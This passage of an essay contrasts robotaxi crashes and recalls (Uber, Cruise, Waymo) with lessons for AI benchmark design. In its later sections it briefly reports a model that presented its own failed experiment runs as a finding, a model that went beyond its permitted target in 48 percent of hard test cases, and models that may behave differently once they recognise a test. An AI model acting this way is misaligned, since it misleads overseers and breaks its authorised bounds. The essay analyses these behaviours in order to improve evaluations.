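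Waymo's researchers published their method in a peer-reviewed journal and reported 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with cyclists over the first 56.7 million miles. After almost five times that distance, the reductions are 93 and 86 percent, so early luck is an unlikely explanation. Waymo also releases the mileage and the list of crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, though they have to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

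The figure for serious crashes is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies that about 58 were expected and three happened. With so few, chance alone means the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 percent. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. If two crashes were added later, the reduction would fall to about 91 percent, which would still be very large.

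The injury figure depends more on an assumption, because Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of crashes nationally that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Differences in the human rate also explain most of the variation in the reduction between cities. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, so the reductions are 90 and 65 percent.

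The comparison is looser than Quartz (2026) suggested when it described the human drivers as covering identical routes during the same period. The mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. None of the five areas gets much snow. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is right for estimating the effect on today's roads but sets a lower standard than a careful driver would. Quartz also reported analysts' objections that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

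The distance is very close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show a death rate as low as the human average, but their figure assumed no deaths. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. The evidence is much stronger for injuries than for deaths.

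A car that breaks a traffic law without hitting anyone does not affect these rates, and most of the known failures of 2025 and 2026 were of that kind. Two earlier crashes had much worse consequences, and each helped end a rival's programme.

### Tempe, 2018: nine classifications in four and a half seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking a bicycle across a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was testing, with an operator in the driver's seat, hit and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*:

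| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Static |
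| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It treated an object with no usable history as static or, if it had classified the object as a vehicle or a bicycle, assumed that it would follow its lane. Neither assumption fits someone walking across a road. The software was also not designed to consider that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

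Boss's software would have made a similar mistake about a person crossing the road, which was harmless in Victorville because nobody walked on the course. Uber used different software, so Boss's design did not cause this crash, but a race without pedestrians gave engineers no practical warning of the problem.

Uber's software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but was programmed to wait one second before responding. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms had been making its cars brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over if necessary. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

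*Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash, says Uber had disabled the emergency braking. This is true of the Volvo's factory-fitted system, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber's own software could brake hard, but only under those conditions.

The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. It travelled about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. If it had braked at once at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's software allowed, its speed at that point would have been

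√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres a second

or about 17 miles per hour. Real brakes take time to build up pressure, so this is a best case. Even so, the rule against braking for an unavoidable collision gave up a large reduction in speed, and pedestrians are much more likely to survive at lower speeds.

Uber added the delay because of phantom obstacles, which had troubled teams since 2004. In a desert race, a false alarm loses a team a few seconds or, at worst, a place in the ranking. On a public road, braking hard for nothing can cause a rear-end crash. Uber's concern was therefore legitimate, but its remedy relied on an operator who was not watching the road.

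In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the collision, and its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan or separate safety division. In the DARPA competitions, each robot had a chase crew whose only job was to watch it. An operator alone in a car that nearly always drives well is likely to stop paying attention.

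Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. At 44 miles per hour, a car travels 79 metres in four seconds, which is enough distance to stop at a gentle 2.5 metres per second squared. But this was Uber's own estimate for a scene it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian. In 2020 Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, the company of Chris Urmson, who had been director of technology for the team that built Boss.

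### San Francisco, 2023: the car that pulled over

In 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing Market Street at Fifth Street and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car started to brake but had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour when it hit her. Few drivers who reacted only once she was in their lane could have avoided hitting her, but a cautious driver might have slowed on noticing a pedestrian in trouble in the next lane.

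The worst failure came next:

1. The car stopped with the woman underneath it.
2. The software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was no longer tracking her as a person.
3. For this kind of collision, the fallback was to leave the traffic lane and pull over.
4. The car set off again, reached about 7 miles per hour and dragged her roughly 20 feet before it stopped for good.

Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the car's data for Cruise's inquiry, found that a camera on the car's left side showed her legs throughout. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

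Pulling over is usually the right fallback, because a car that stays in a live lane can cause another crash. Here, though, the car should have stayed where it was. The right fallback depends on what has just happened, which the software had wrongly identified. The contests never tested this decision. After the collisions in Victorville, officials decided when the robots could continue. CARLA's contest deducts points when a car hits a simulated pedestrian, but the car then continues its route.

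Cruise failed to fully disclose the crash when its staff met NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff tried to show the full video but did not mention the dragging. They relied on the video "to speak for itself", although a poor internet connection interrupted it in some of the meetings. More than 100 employees already knew what had happened after the first stop. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA and its account to journalists.

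The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and then recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

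Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but found no deliberate plan to deceive them. Cruise had paid for the inquiry, so that last finding deserves some caution, though the report was damaging enough to Cruise to be credible. Regulators learn about most crashes from the company whose car was involved, whereas officials at a DARPA race followed every vehicle and saw what it did, so this failure could hardly have occurred there.

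### Pedestrians who appear from behind something

In January 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle and that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. According to the company's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. If those figures are right, the car did better than most people would have. But a careful driver might have driven past the school more slowly to begin with, and a model of reaction times does not account for that.

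A closed-road experiment gave a much worse result for a similar situation. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to invent dangerous scenes in the CARLA simulator, then adjusted the surrounding traffic to block the test car's view and its escape routes. They recreated two of the scenes with a real vehicle and ran each 15 times. When a pedestrian emerged from behind cover, the vehicle reacted too late in 11 runs. In an unprotected left turn, it failed to avoid an accelerating scooter in nine.

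Liu and colleagues did not identify the vehicle. They obscured its appearance for commercial confidentiality and did not describe its driving software, so readers cannot tell whether it resembled the simple learned models in their simulations, a prototype or a product. The result therefore does not show how Waymo or any other commercial service would perform. Because there were only 15 runs, the vehicle's true rate of late reactions in this one scene could be from about 45 to 92 percent.

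They called the results "definitive" evidence that their scenarios find physical risks, which is too strong. They limited the vehicle's speed for safety but gave neither the speed nor the distance at which the pedestrian appeared, and they did not test human drivers in the same scene. If a person steps out eight metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour, the car needs almost five metres to stop with firm braking at 7 metres per second squared. That leaves less than 0.4 seconds to react, which is too little for most people. The experiment was still a sensible use of simulation, because it showed that at least one real vehicle failed repeatedly in a scene that a simulation had suggested.

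### School buses and the fix that did not end the problem

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights and has its stop arm out. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports of a Waymo car driving around such a bus (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's software had long included a rule to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After that, a car would stop correctly, then calculate that it might be obstructing the bus and drive on to clear the way. The rule had caused no known trouble of this kind before the release. XAV-250's recovery timer had caused a similar surprise in 2007.

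Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions. Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passes, though some of those not among the 12 may have had other causes. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited the district's count in an e-mail asking whether Waymo would stop driving during school runs.

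NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January before any other vehicle did. The car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the agent's mistake is understandable.

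Remote help can save time, as Boss's team had argued, but it can also replace a safe decision with an unsafe one. The car in Austin was already acting correctly, and waiting would have delayed it by perhaps a minute.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the update. This is a good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence that the update achieved nothing, since the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair and the fleet has grown since. A fair test would compare illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the update.

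### Closed lanes, floods and police officers

Waymo cars also had trouble with construction zones on freeways. The Washington Times (2026) reported that they had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones near Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), this may happen because the software does not recognise the construction zone or because it gives too much priority to avoiding another hazard.

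Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, a repost of NHTSA's recall summary. Waymo then recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. It recorded another three on 9 November, when cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

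California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt near Burlingame and that it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). This reply does not contradict the DMV's warning, because workers in a closed lane have little protection from a car at freeway speed, and 11 incidents without a collision do not prove that the next one would be harmless. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so its excellent results do not apply to this risk.

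By the end of November Waymo had filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned the closed lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had already corrected the second fault with new software. For the closed lanes, it was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

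Waymo had taken a similar step over flooding. In May 2026 it reported, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane it could not cross. According to NHTSA's letter about the recall, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent repair. Narrowing the operating domain like this is a responsible response, but an entrant in a race can't do it, because a team that declines part of the course does not finish.

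These cars often detected what mattered. They slowed for the water and stopped for the bus, and at least some of the freeway incidents may have begun with an attempt to avoid another hazard. The software then prioritized the wrong consideration. Talos's recovery timer had the same weakness at the roadblock in 2007. Testing one rule at a time is unlikely to find such faults, because each rule works correctly on its own.

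Emergency scenes had been a known difficulty since at least 2023, when San Francisco's fire department complained repeatedly about driverless cars blocking its crews. That August, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to a call, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. At such scenes, things that aren't on the car's map, such as an officer's gesture or a hose across the street, can override the ordinary rules of the road.

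### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions, some long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo said afterwards that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that they could go, and the power outage produced so many requests at once that the answers came late. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power outages so that they could proceed with less delay.

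A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how quickly this can happen. Suppose 300 cars share 20 remote agents, and each request takes half a minute to answer, so the agents can deal with 40 a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, only five requests arrive per minute. Now suppose that dark signals make every car ask after three minutes of driving. The agents can give each car an answer only once every

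300 / 40 = 7.5 minutes

so each car drives for three minutes and stands at a junction for about four and a half. Nothing is broken in any single car. The delay comes from all of them needing the same people at the same time.

The stationary cars then make the traffic worse, which may lead to help requests from other cars. Waymo's remedy reduces the number of requests, but it also removes a check the company had considered worthwhile. More agents would also help, though they would have little to do on a normal day.

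The Urban Challenge could not have produced this failure, because its 11 finalists mostly ran different software and the rules banned remote help. A taxi fleet runs nearly the same software in every car, so a situation that makes one car fail can make hundreds fail at once. Crash rates per mile do not measure this risk, since they are much the same whether a hundred cars stop on one night or on a hundred different nights.

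### What the contests had staged

Some failures on public roads had already appeared in competitions. Teams had struggled with phantom obstacles since the first desert race, with slow and stopped road users in Victorville, and with blocked roads in qualifying there. The contests did not solve these problems, and engineers later met them again at higher speeds and with people around the car. Waymo's low injury rate on city streets suggests that it now handles the most common versions well. The freeway closures are harder than DARPA's roadblocks because cones can leave an open lane beside a closed one and the car has far less time to choose.

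A second group of failures involved situations that organisers could have included in a contest if they had thought of them. DARPA could have parked a school bus on the Victorville course or had an official direct traffic at a junction. Neither would have been technically difficult, but no list of staged scenes would have covered everything that Waymo's cars have since encountered.

The last four rows of the table differ from the others because they concern what happens after a crash, or how a company runs its fleet and control room and deals with a regulator. A contest that scores one car on one course cannot test most of these things.

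| Failure on public roads | Had a contest staged it? | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Braking delayed because of earlier false alarms (Uber) | Partly | Phantom obstacles in all three DARPA races, but no pedestrian at risk |
| Wrong prediction for a slow road user (Uber) | Partly | Talos and other robots in 2007; simulated pedestrians in CARLA's later contests |
| Entering closed freeway lanes (Waymo) | Partly | Roadblocks at low speed in 2007; construction sites in CARLA |
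| Passing a stopped school bus (Waymo) | No | Stop signs and queues |
| Not stopping for a flooded lane (Waymo) | No | Simulated rain |
| Not staying stopped for a police officer's signal (Waymo) | No | An ambulance approaching from behind in CARLA |
| Moving with a person under the car (Cruise) | No | Collisions in 2007, after which officials took charge |
| Many cars of one fleet stopping at once (Waymo) | No | Officials pausing every robot deliberately |
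| Remote staff overloaded or mistaken (Waymo) | No | None in the DARPA races, which banned remote help |
| Incomplete disclosure after a crash (Cruise) | No | None, because officials watched the vehicles themselves |

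## What the record means for AI challenges and evaluations

Tests of language models and other AI systems have many of the same problems as driving contests. The organisers choose the tasks, decide how much help to supply and turn the results into a ranking. Buyers and journalists then treat the ranking as a guide to how well each system will do at real work.

### One model, two scores

In March 2026, the ARC Prize foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so a system has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3 percent on the foundation's standard setup.

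The two setups differ in how much the software around the model carries over from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both and reports results for an earlier version of the model. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, software features from the model's provider also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

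| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | No figure given |

The dispute behind these two columns began in July. The technology news site The Decoder reported that an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 percent on the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI blamed the setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With two features switched on, OpenAI's model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that a single setup without provider-specific settings kept comparisons fair. It now publishes and labels both results.

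That is a good solution, because the scores have different uses. The adapted score is the better guide for someone who will use the model with its provider's memory features. The standard score is better for comparing providers, and it should concern any company that plans to connect the model to simpler software. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, and it did better with no reasoning (35.2) than with a little (17.5). On the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9. The model could clearly solve the games, but its performance was not robust to losing its memory.

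Announcements and headlines can easily omit the setup. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quoted the 99.9 percent, and the headline of TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) gave the 100 percent. A reader would not guess from either figure that Claude Fable 5.2 was almost 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup.

### A tie on the index, 17 points apart at work

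The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

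An earlier round in October had used the same approach. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored each piece of work against the requirements that a human employee would have to meet, so 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The leaders then, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also averaged 65 percent. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment on other models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It reported the empty answers as an important finding about those models.

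Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work, so a score of 65 percent is misleading if read as nearly two-thirds of a job. Miles completed in the 2004 desert race were misleading in much the same way. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do, including that testers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train for the test.

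An index can also hide opposite strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, with a record score in mathematics, but three points behind in software engineering. A different test can even reverse the order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall although it did badly at software engineering. Buyers should therefore look for the test that most resembles their own work, which the overall ranking does little to identify.

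The 17-point gap is itself uncertain. The October round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Suppose a later round had the same number, and the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average gap would be

25 / √11 ≈ 7.5 points

and the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0 to 34. Hong's result is good evidence that the index misses something, but weaker evidence of how much better Fable 5.2 is.

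### DARPA's contest for software that repairs software

DARPA applied some lessons from its races to the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that automatically find and repair security flaws in widely used open-source programs. Seven teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Team Atlanta, made up of researchers from universities and Samsung, won $4 million. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori won $3 million and $1.5 million, respectively.

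The organisers planted flaws in real programs. A team earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch that removed it without breaking the program's tests. The points for both fell over time, to as little as half. The organisers also reduced the scores of teams that submitted too many wrong answers. This scoring was a clear improvement on a race that rewards only the fastest finisher, because it penalised false alarms and gave the most points for patches, which protect users. However, a patch can pass the available tests and still be wrong.

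Together, the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Organisers can count the planted flaws that the systems missed, but nobody knows how many real ones they missed. The real flaws they did find show that the systems can do more than find what organisers have hidden.

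The total of 54 combines the flaws found by all seven systems. Together, the systems can find far more than each finds alone, just as a large field of unreliable robots will probably include one that finishes the course. Someone who installed only one of the systems should expect it to find fewer flaws.

The teams released their systems as open-source software, and DARPA and its partner agency for health research offered another $1.4 million for using them in critical software. The entries had relied on the contest's cloud computers, which made them hard to use elsewhere. Trail of Bits built a version that runs on a laptop, and Team Atlanta later developed a common framework for running such systems outside the contest. Requiring teams to publish their systems was one of the contest's best rules, but it would have been more useful if they had also had to show that their software ran on somebody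 else's machines.

### Engineering for the contest's clock

Contest limits shape AI systems, as they shaped the robots. The 2026 ARC Prize competition gave entrants a fixed computer, a time limit and no internet. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used a language model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At the usual 16 bits each, these would need about 352 gigabytes, far more than the single graphics card in the ARC-AGI-3 contest could hold. Frieder removed parts of the network, stored much of the rest at three bits per parameter and retrained the model to limit the loss in performance.

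This work is useful to anyone who wants to run a large model cheaply. Other choices make sense only inside the contest. One ARC-AGI-3 submission, for example, switched to a differently trained version of its model after six of the nine permitted hours. Frieder concluded that the high scores came from many such choices together, which makes it hard to tell how much of a score depends on the contest's computer and time limit.

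### Ten successes in a row

An AI system that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, chance of succeeding ten times in a row, provided the runs are independent. Testers can also estimate this kind of reliability without assuming a success rate. If a system succeeds in c of n runs, the estimated chance that k runs would all succeed is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, the answer is exactly one half, because a random choice of five runs includes the single failure half the time.

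An average success rate over many tasks doesn't show whether failures are spread across all the tasks or concentrated in a few. Suppose one system succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 90 percent of the tasks and always fails on the rest. If testers run every task ten times, the first system will have a perfect record on about 35 percent of the tasks and the second on 90 percent. The second system is usually more useful because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

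Some evidence suggests that failures are closer to the second kind. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing services for AI, ran each of its office tasks five times. When models from two developers failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71 percent of the time, compared with the 30 percent expected by chance. Toloka has a commercial interest in finding such blind spots, so the figures need confirmation. If they are roughly right, checking one model's work with another will catch fewer errors than it would if the models' errors were independent, and running the same task again will often repeat the mistake.

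Long tasks are harder because the system has to avoid serious errors throughout. The ORGWorld benchmark tested 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties changed and they had to follow an organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 other models each completed less than 20 percent.

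If failures were equally likely in every hour, these results would imply hourly success rates of about 96 percent for Fable 5.2, 94 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and below 84 percent for the 13 weaker models. The two leaders would look almost equal in a one-hour test. Fable 5.2 would have only a 16 percent chance of completing five days in a row.

Real failures may not be spread evenly. Princeton's memory bug in 2005, for example, built up slowly. Models can also be very reliable in a narrow setting. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models now win more than 90 percent of runs of the strategy game Slay the Spire at its basic difficulty. This is strong evidence of reliability at that level, and the harder levels would be a natural test of robustness.

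### Hidden tasks and changed conditions

Organisers should keep the final tasks secret and vary the conditions in ways that entrants cannot prepare for one by one. The two ARC Prize contests hosted on Kaggle in 2026 received 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams, nearly 12 per team. If chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 12 equally good entries will on average score about 3.3 points above its true level. Ranking the finalists on a fresh set of tasks removes this inflation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the ARC Prize Foundation reports the best scores only on hidden tasks for a similar reason.

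Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in the test. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four. Independent reviewers with confidential access could help. Testers also have to send the tasks to a company's servers to test its model, so a hidden set becomes less secret with use. Tasks also become less useful as scores rise. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles, rose from 24 to 91 percent in a year, and the foundation is already developing its next test.

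To measure robustness, organisers also need pairs of tasks that differ in only one respect. The paired driving routes of Gerstenecker and colleagues are a good model. They averaged only 219 metres, so that each failure had one likely cause. But pairing roughly doubles the number of tasks, and short tasks miss failures that build up over hours. Organisers must also check that every task is solvable. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two untrained testers had solved.

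### Repetition and its price

Each system should attempt the same task several times, because five clean qualifying runs are better evidence of a robot's reliability than one fast run. The same is true of a program that handles invoices. Some attempts should last as long as the real job, and organisers should publish the results for each task as well as the average.

Repeating an evaluation can be expensive. One pass of GPT-6 Astra through ARC-AGI-3 cost ARC Prize between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings. Ten passes at the setting that scored 99.9 percent would cost nearly $190,000. Where people have to grade the work, as at Epoch, every repetition also takes up an expert's time. A cheaper design would run all the tasks once, then repeat a random sample.

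### Help and harm on separate lines

Organisers should count every intervention and say what it was. The euROBIN project, a European network of robotics laboratories, built this into a contest held in Nancy, France, in 2024. Serra, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions*, give the score for each completed step of a task as

l × (b × (1 + q/50) − p)

Here b is the basic number of points, q is a referee's mark from 0 to 10 for performance quality, and p is the penalty for faults such as collisions. The factor l is between 0 and 1, and is lower if a person operated the robot remotely. A team can therefore ask for help and still score points, which was not possible in DARPA's 2007 competition. It is hard to decide what counts as help. A person who corrects a robot's arm has clearly intervened, but an engineer who wrote 20 pages of instructions for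 a language model the night before has arguably intervened too.

The same formula shows why harm needs a line of its own. To encourage sharing, the organisers multiplied the score by ten if the robot used a component from another team. Suppose a step is worth 100 points, remote control halves the score, and collisions cost 30. A robot that completes the step by itself without a collision earns 100. One that a person steers into the furniture, using a borrowed component, earns

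10 × 0.5 × (100 − 30) = 350

and its team keeps 262.5 after paying a quarter to the component's developer. The bonus was reasonable for a contest about sharing, and the numbers for remote control and collisions are invented. But any single score lets enough of one thing make up for any amount of another. CARLA's old driving score had a related fault, since it rewarded cars for stopping early.

OpenAI has measured one kind of harm separately. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, it built a test of whether a model facing a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. An ordinary performance score would not have revealed this large improvement. But the test is OpenAI's own, modelled on an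 incident the company already knew about. If the test had 100 independent cases, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent.

Separate figures for harm and performance make it harder to name a winner. Organisers can set a maximum rate of harm for prize eligibility, then rank the entrants within that limit by performance.

### Logs, and failures examined together

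Entrants should publish their logs, and organisers should set aside money and time for studying failures after the event. ARC Prize learned from recordings of its games that GPT-6 Astra had invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves. Halfway through the 2026 contest, it also paid prizes for the best open-source solutions so that other entrants could build on them (ARC Prize, 2026). Tufa Labs won this first prize and, despite publishing early, also won the final ARC-AGI-3 ranking.

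Logs of language models can omit important information. On the adapted setup, ARC Prize cannot read the hidden reasoning that the provider's software carries forward, although this reasoning raised the score by 37 points. Providers have commercial reasons to keep it private, but they could let an independent examiner read it after a serious failure.

When a failure involves two systems, one system's log is rarely enough to explain it. MIT and Cornell could explain their 2007 collision only because they combined their logs. AI agents from different companies increasingly interact, so organisers should require entrants to agree to joint analysis before the event, when no one has a failure to hide. Lawyers will object that the records could be used in court, and some companies may stay away.

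### Saying what a win proves

Organisers should state before the event what a winning result would and would not show. ARC Prize did this unusually well. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", meaning an AI that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person. After GPT-6 Astra came within a tenth of a point of a perfect score, ARC Prize repeated this and explained that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

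Stating such a limit reduces publicity. Sponsors would rather pay for a breakthrough that doesn't come with nine listed conditions, and a disclaimer does little if the headline omits it.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Anyone can copy a program and run it a thousand times from the same starting point, whereas a single crash can destroy a physical robot. This makes reliability far easier to measure in software, so organisers of AI contests have less excuse for relying on one attempt. But repeated runs also give entrants thousands of chances to tune their systems to the test, which DARPA's teams never had.

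A language model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

General-purpose models have no clear operating domain. A robotaxi company can keep its cars off freeways or stop them in a flood, but people may use the same language model to draft a contract and to change a hospital's software. It is much harder to draw a representative sample of such work than of the streets of Phoenix, so test results are a weaker guide to performance in use.

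However, people can often check a model's work, such as a patch or a chart, before it does any harm, whereas a car has to act within a second. Epoch dropped one task from its tests because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt most of the time, and the group now partly automates that step. That success rate would be far too low for braking at a crossing, but it is good enough here because a bad chart wastes only a minute of a colleague's time. The comparison with cars applies best to AI agents that act without review, for instance by sending payments or deleting files.

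### When one success is enough

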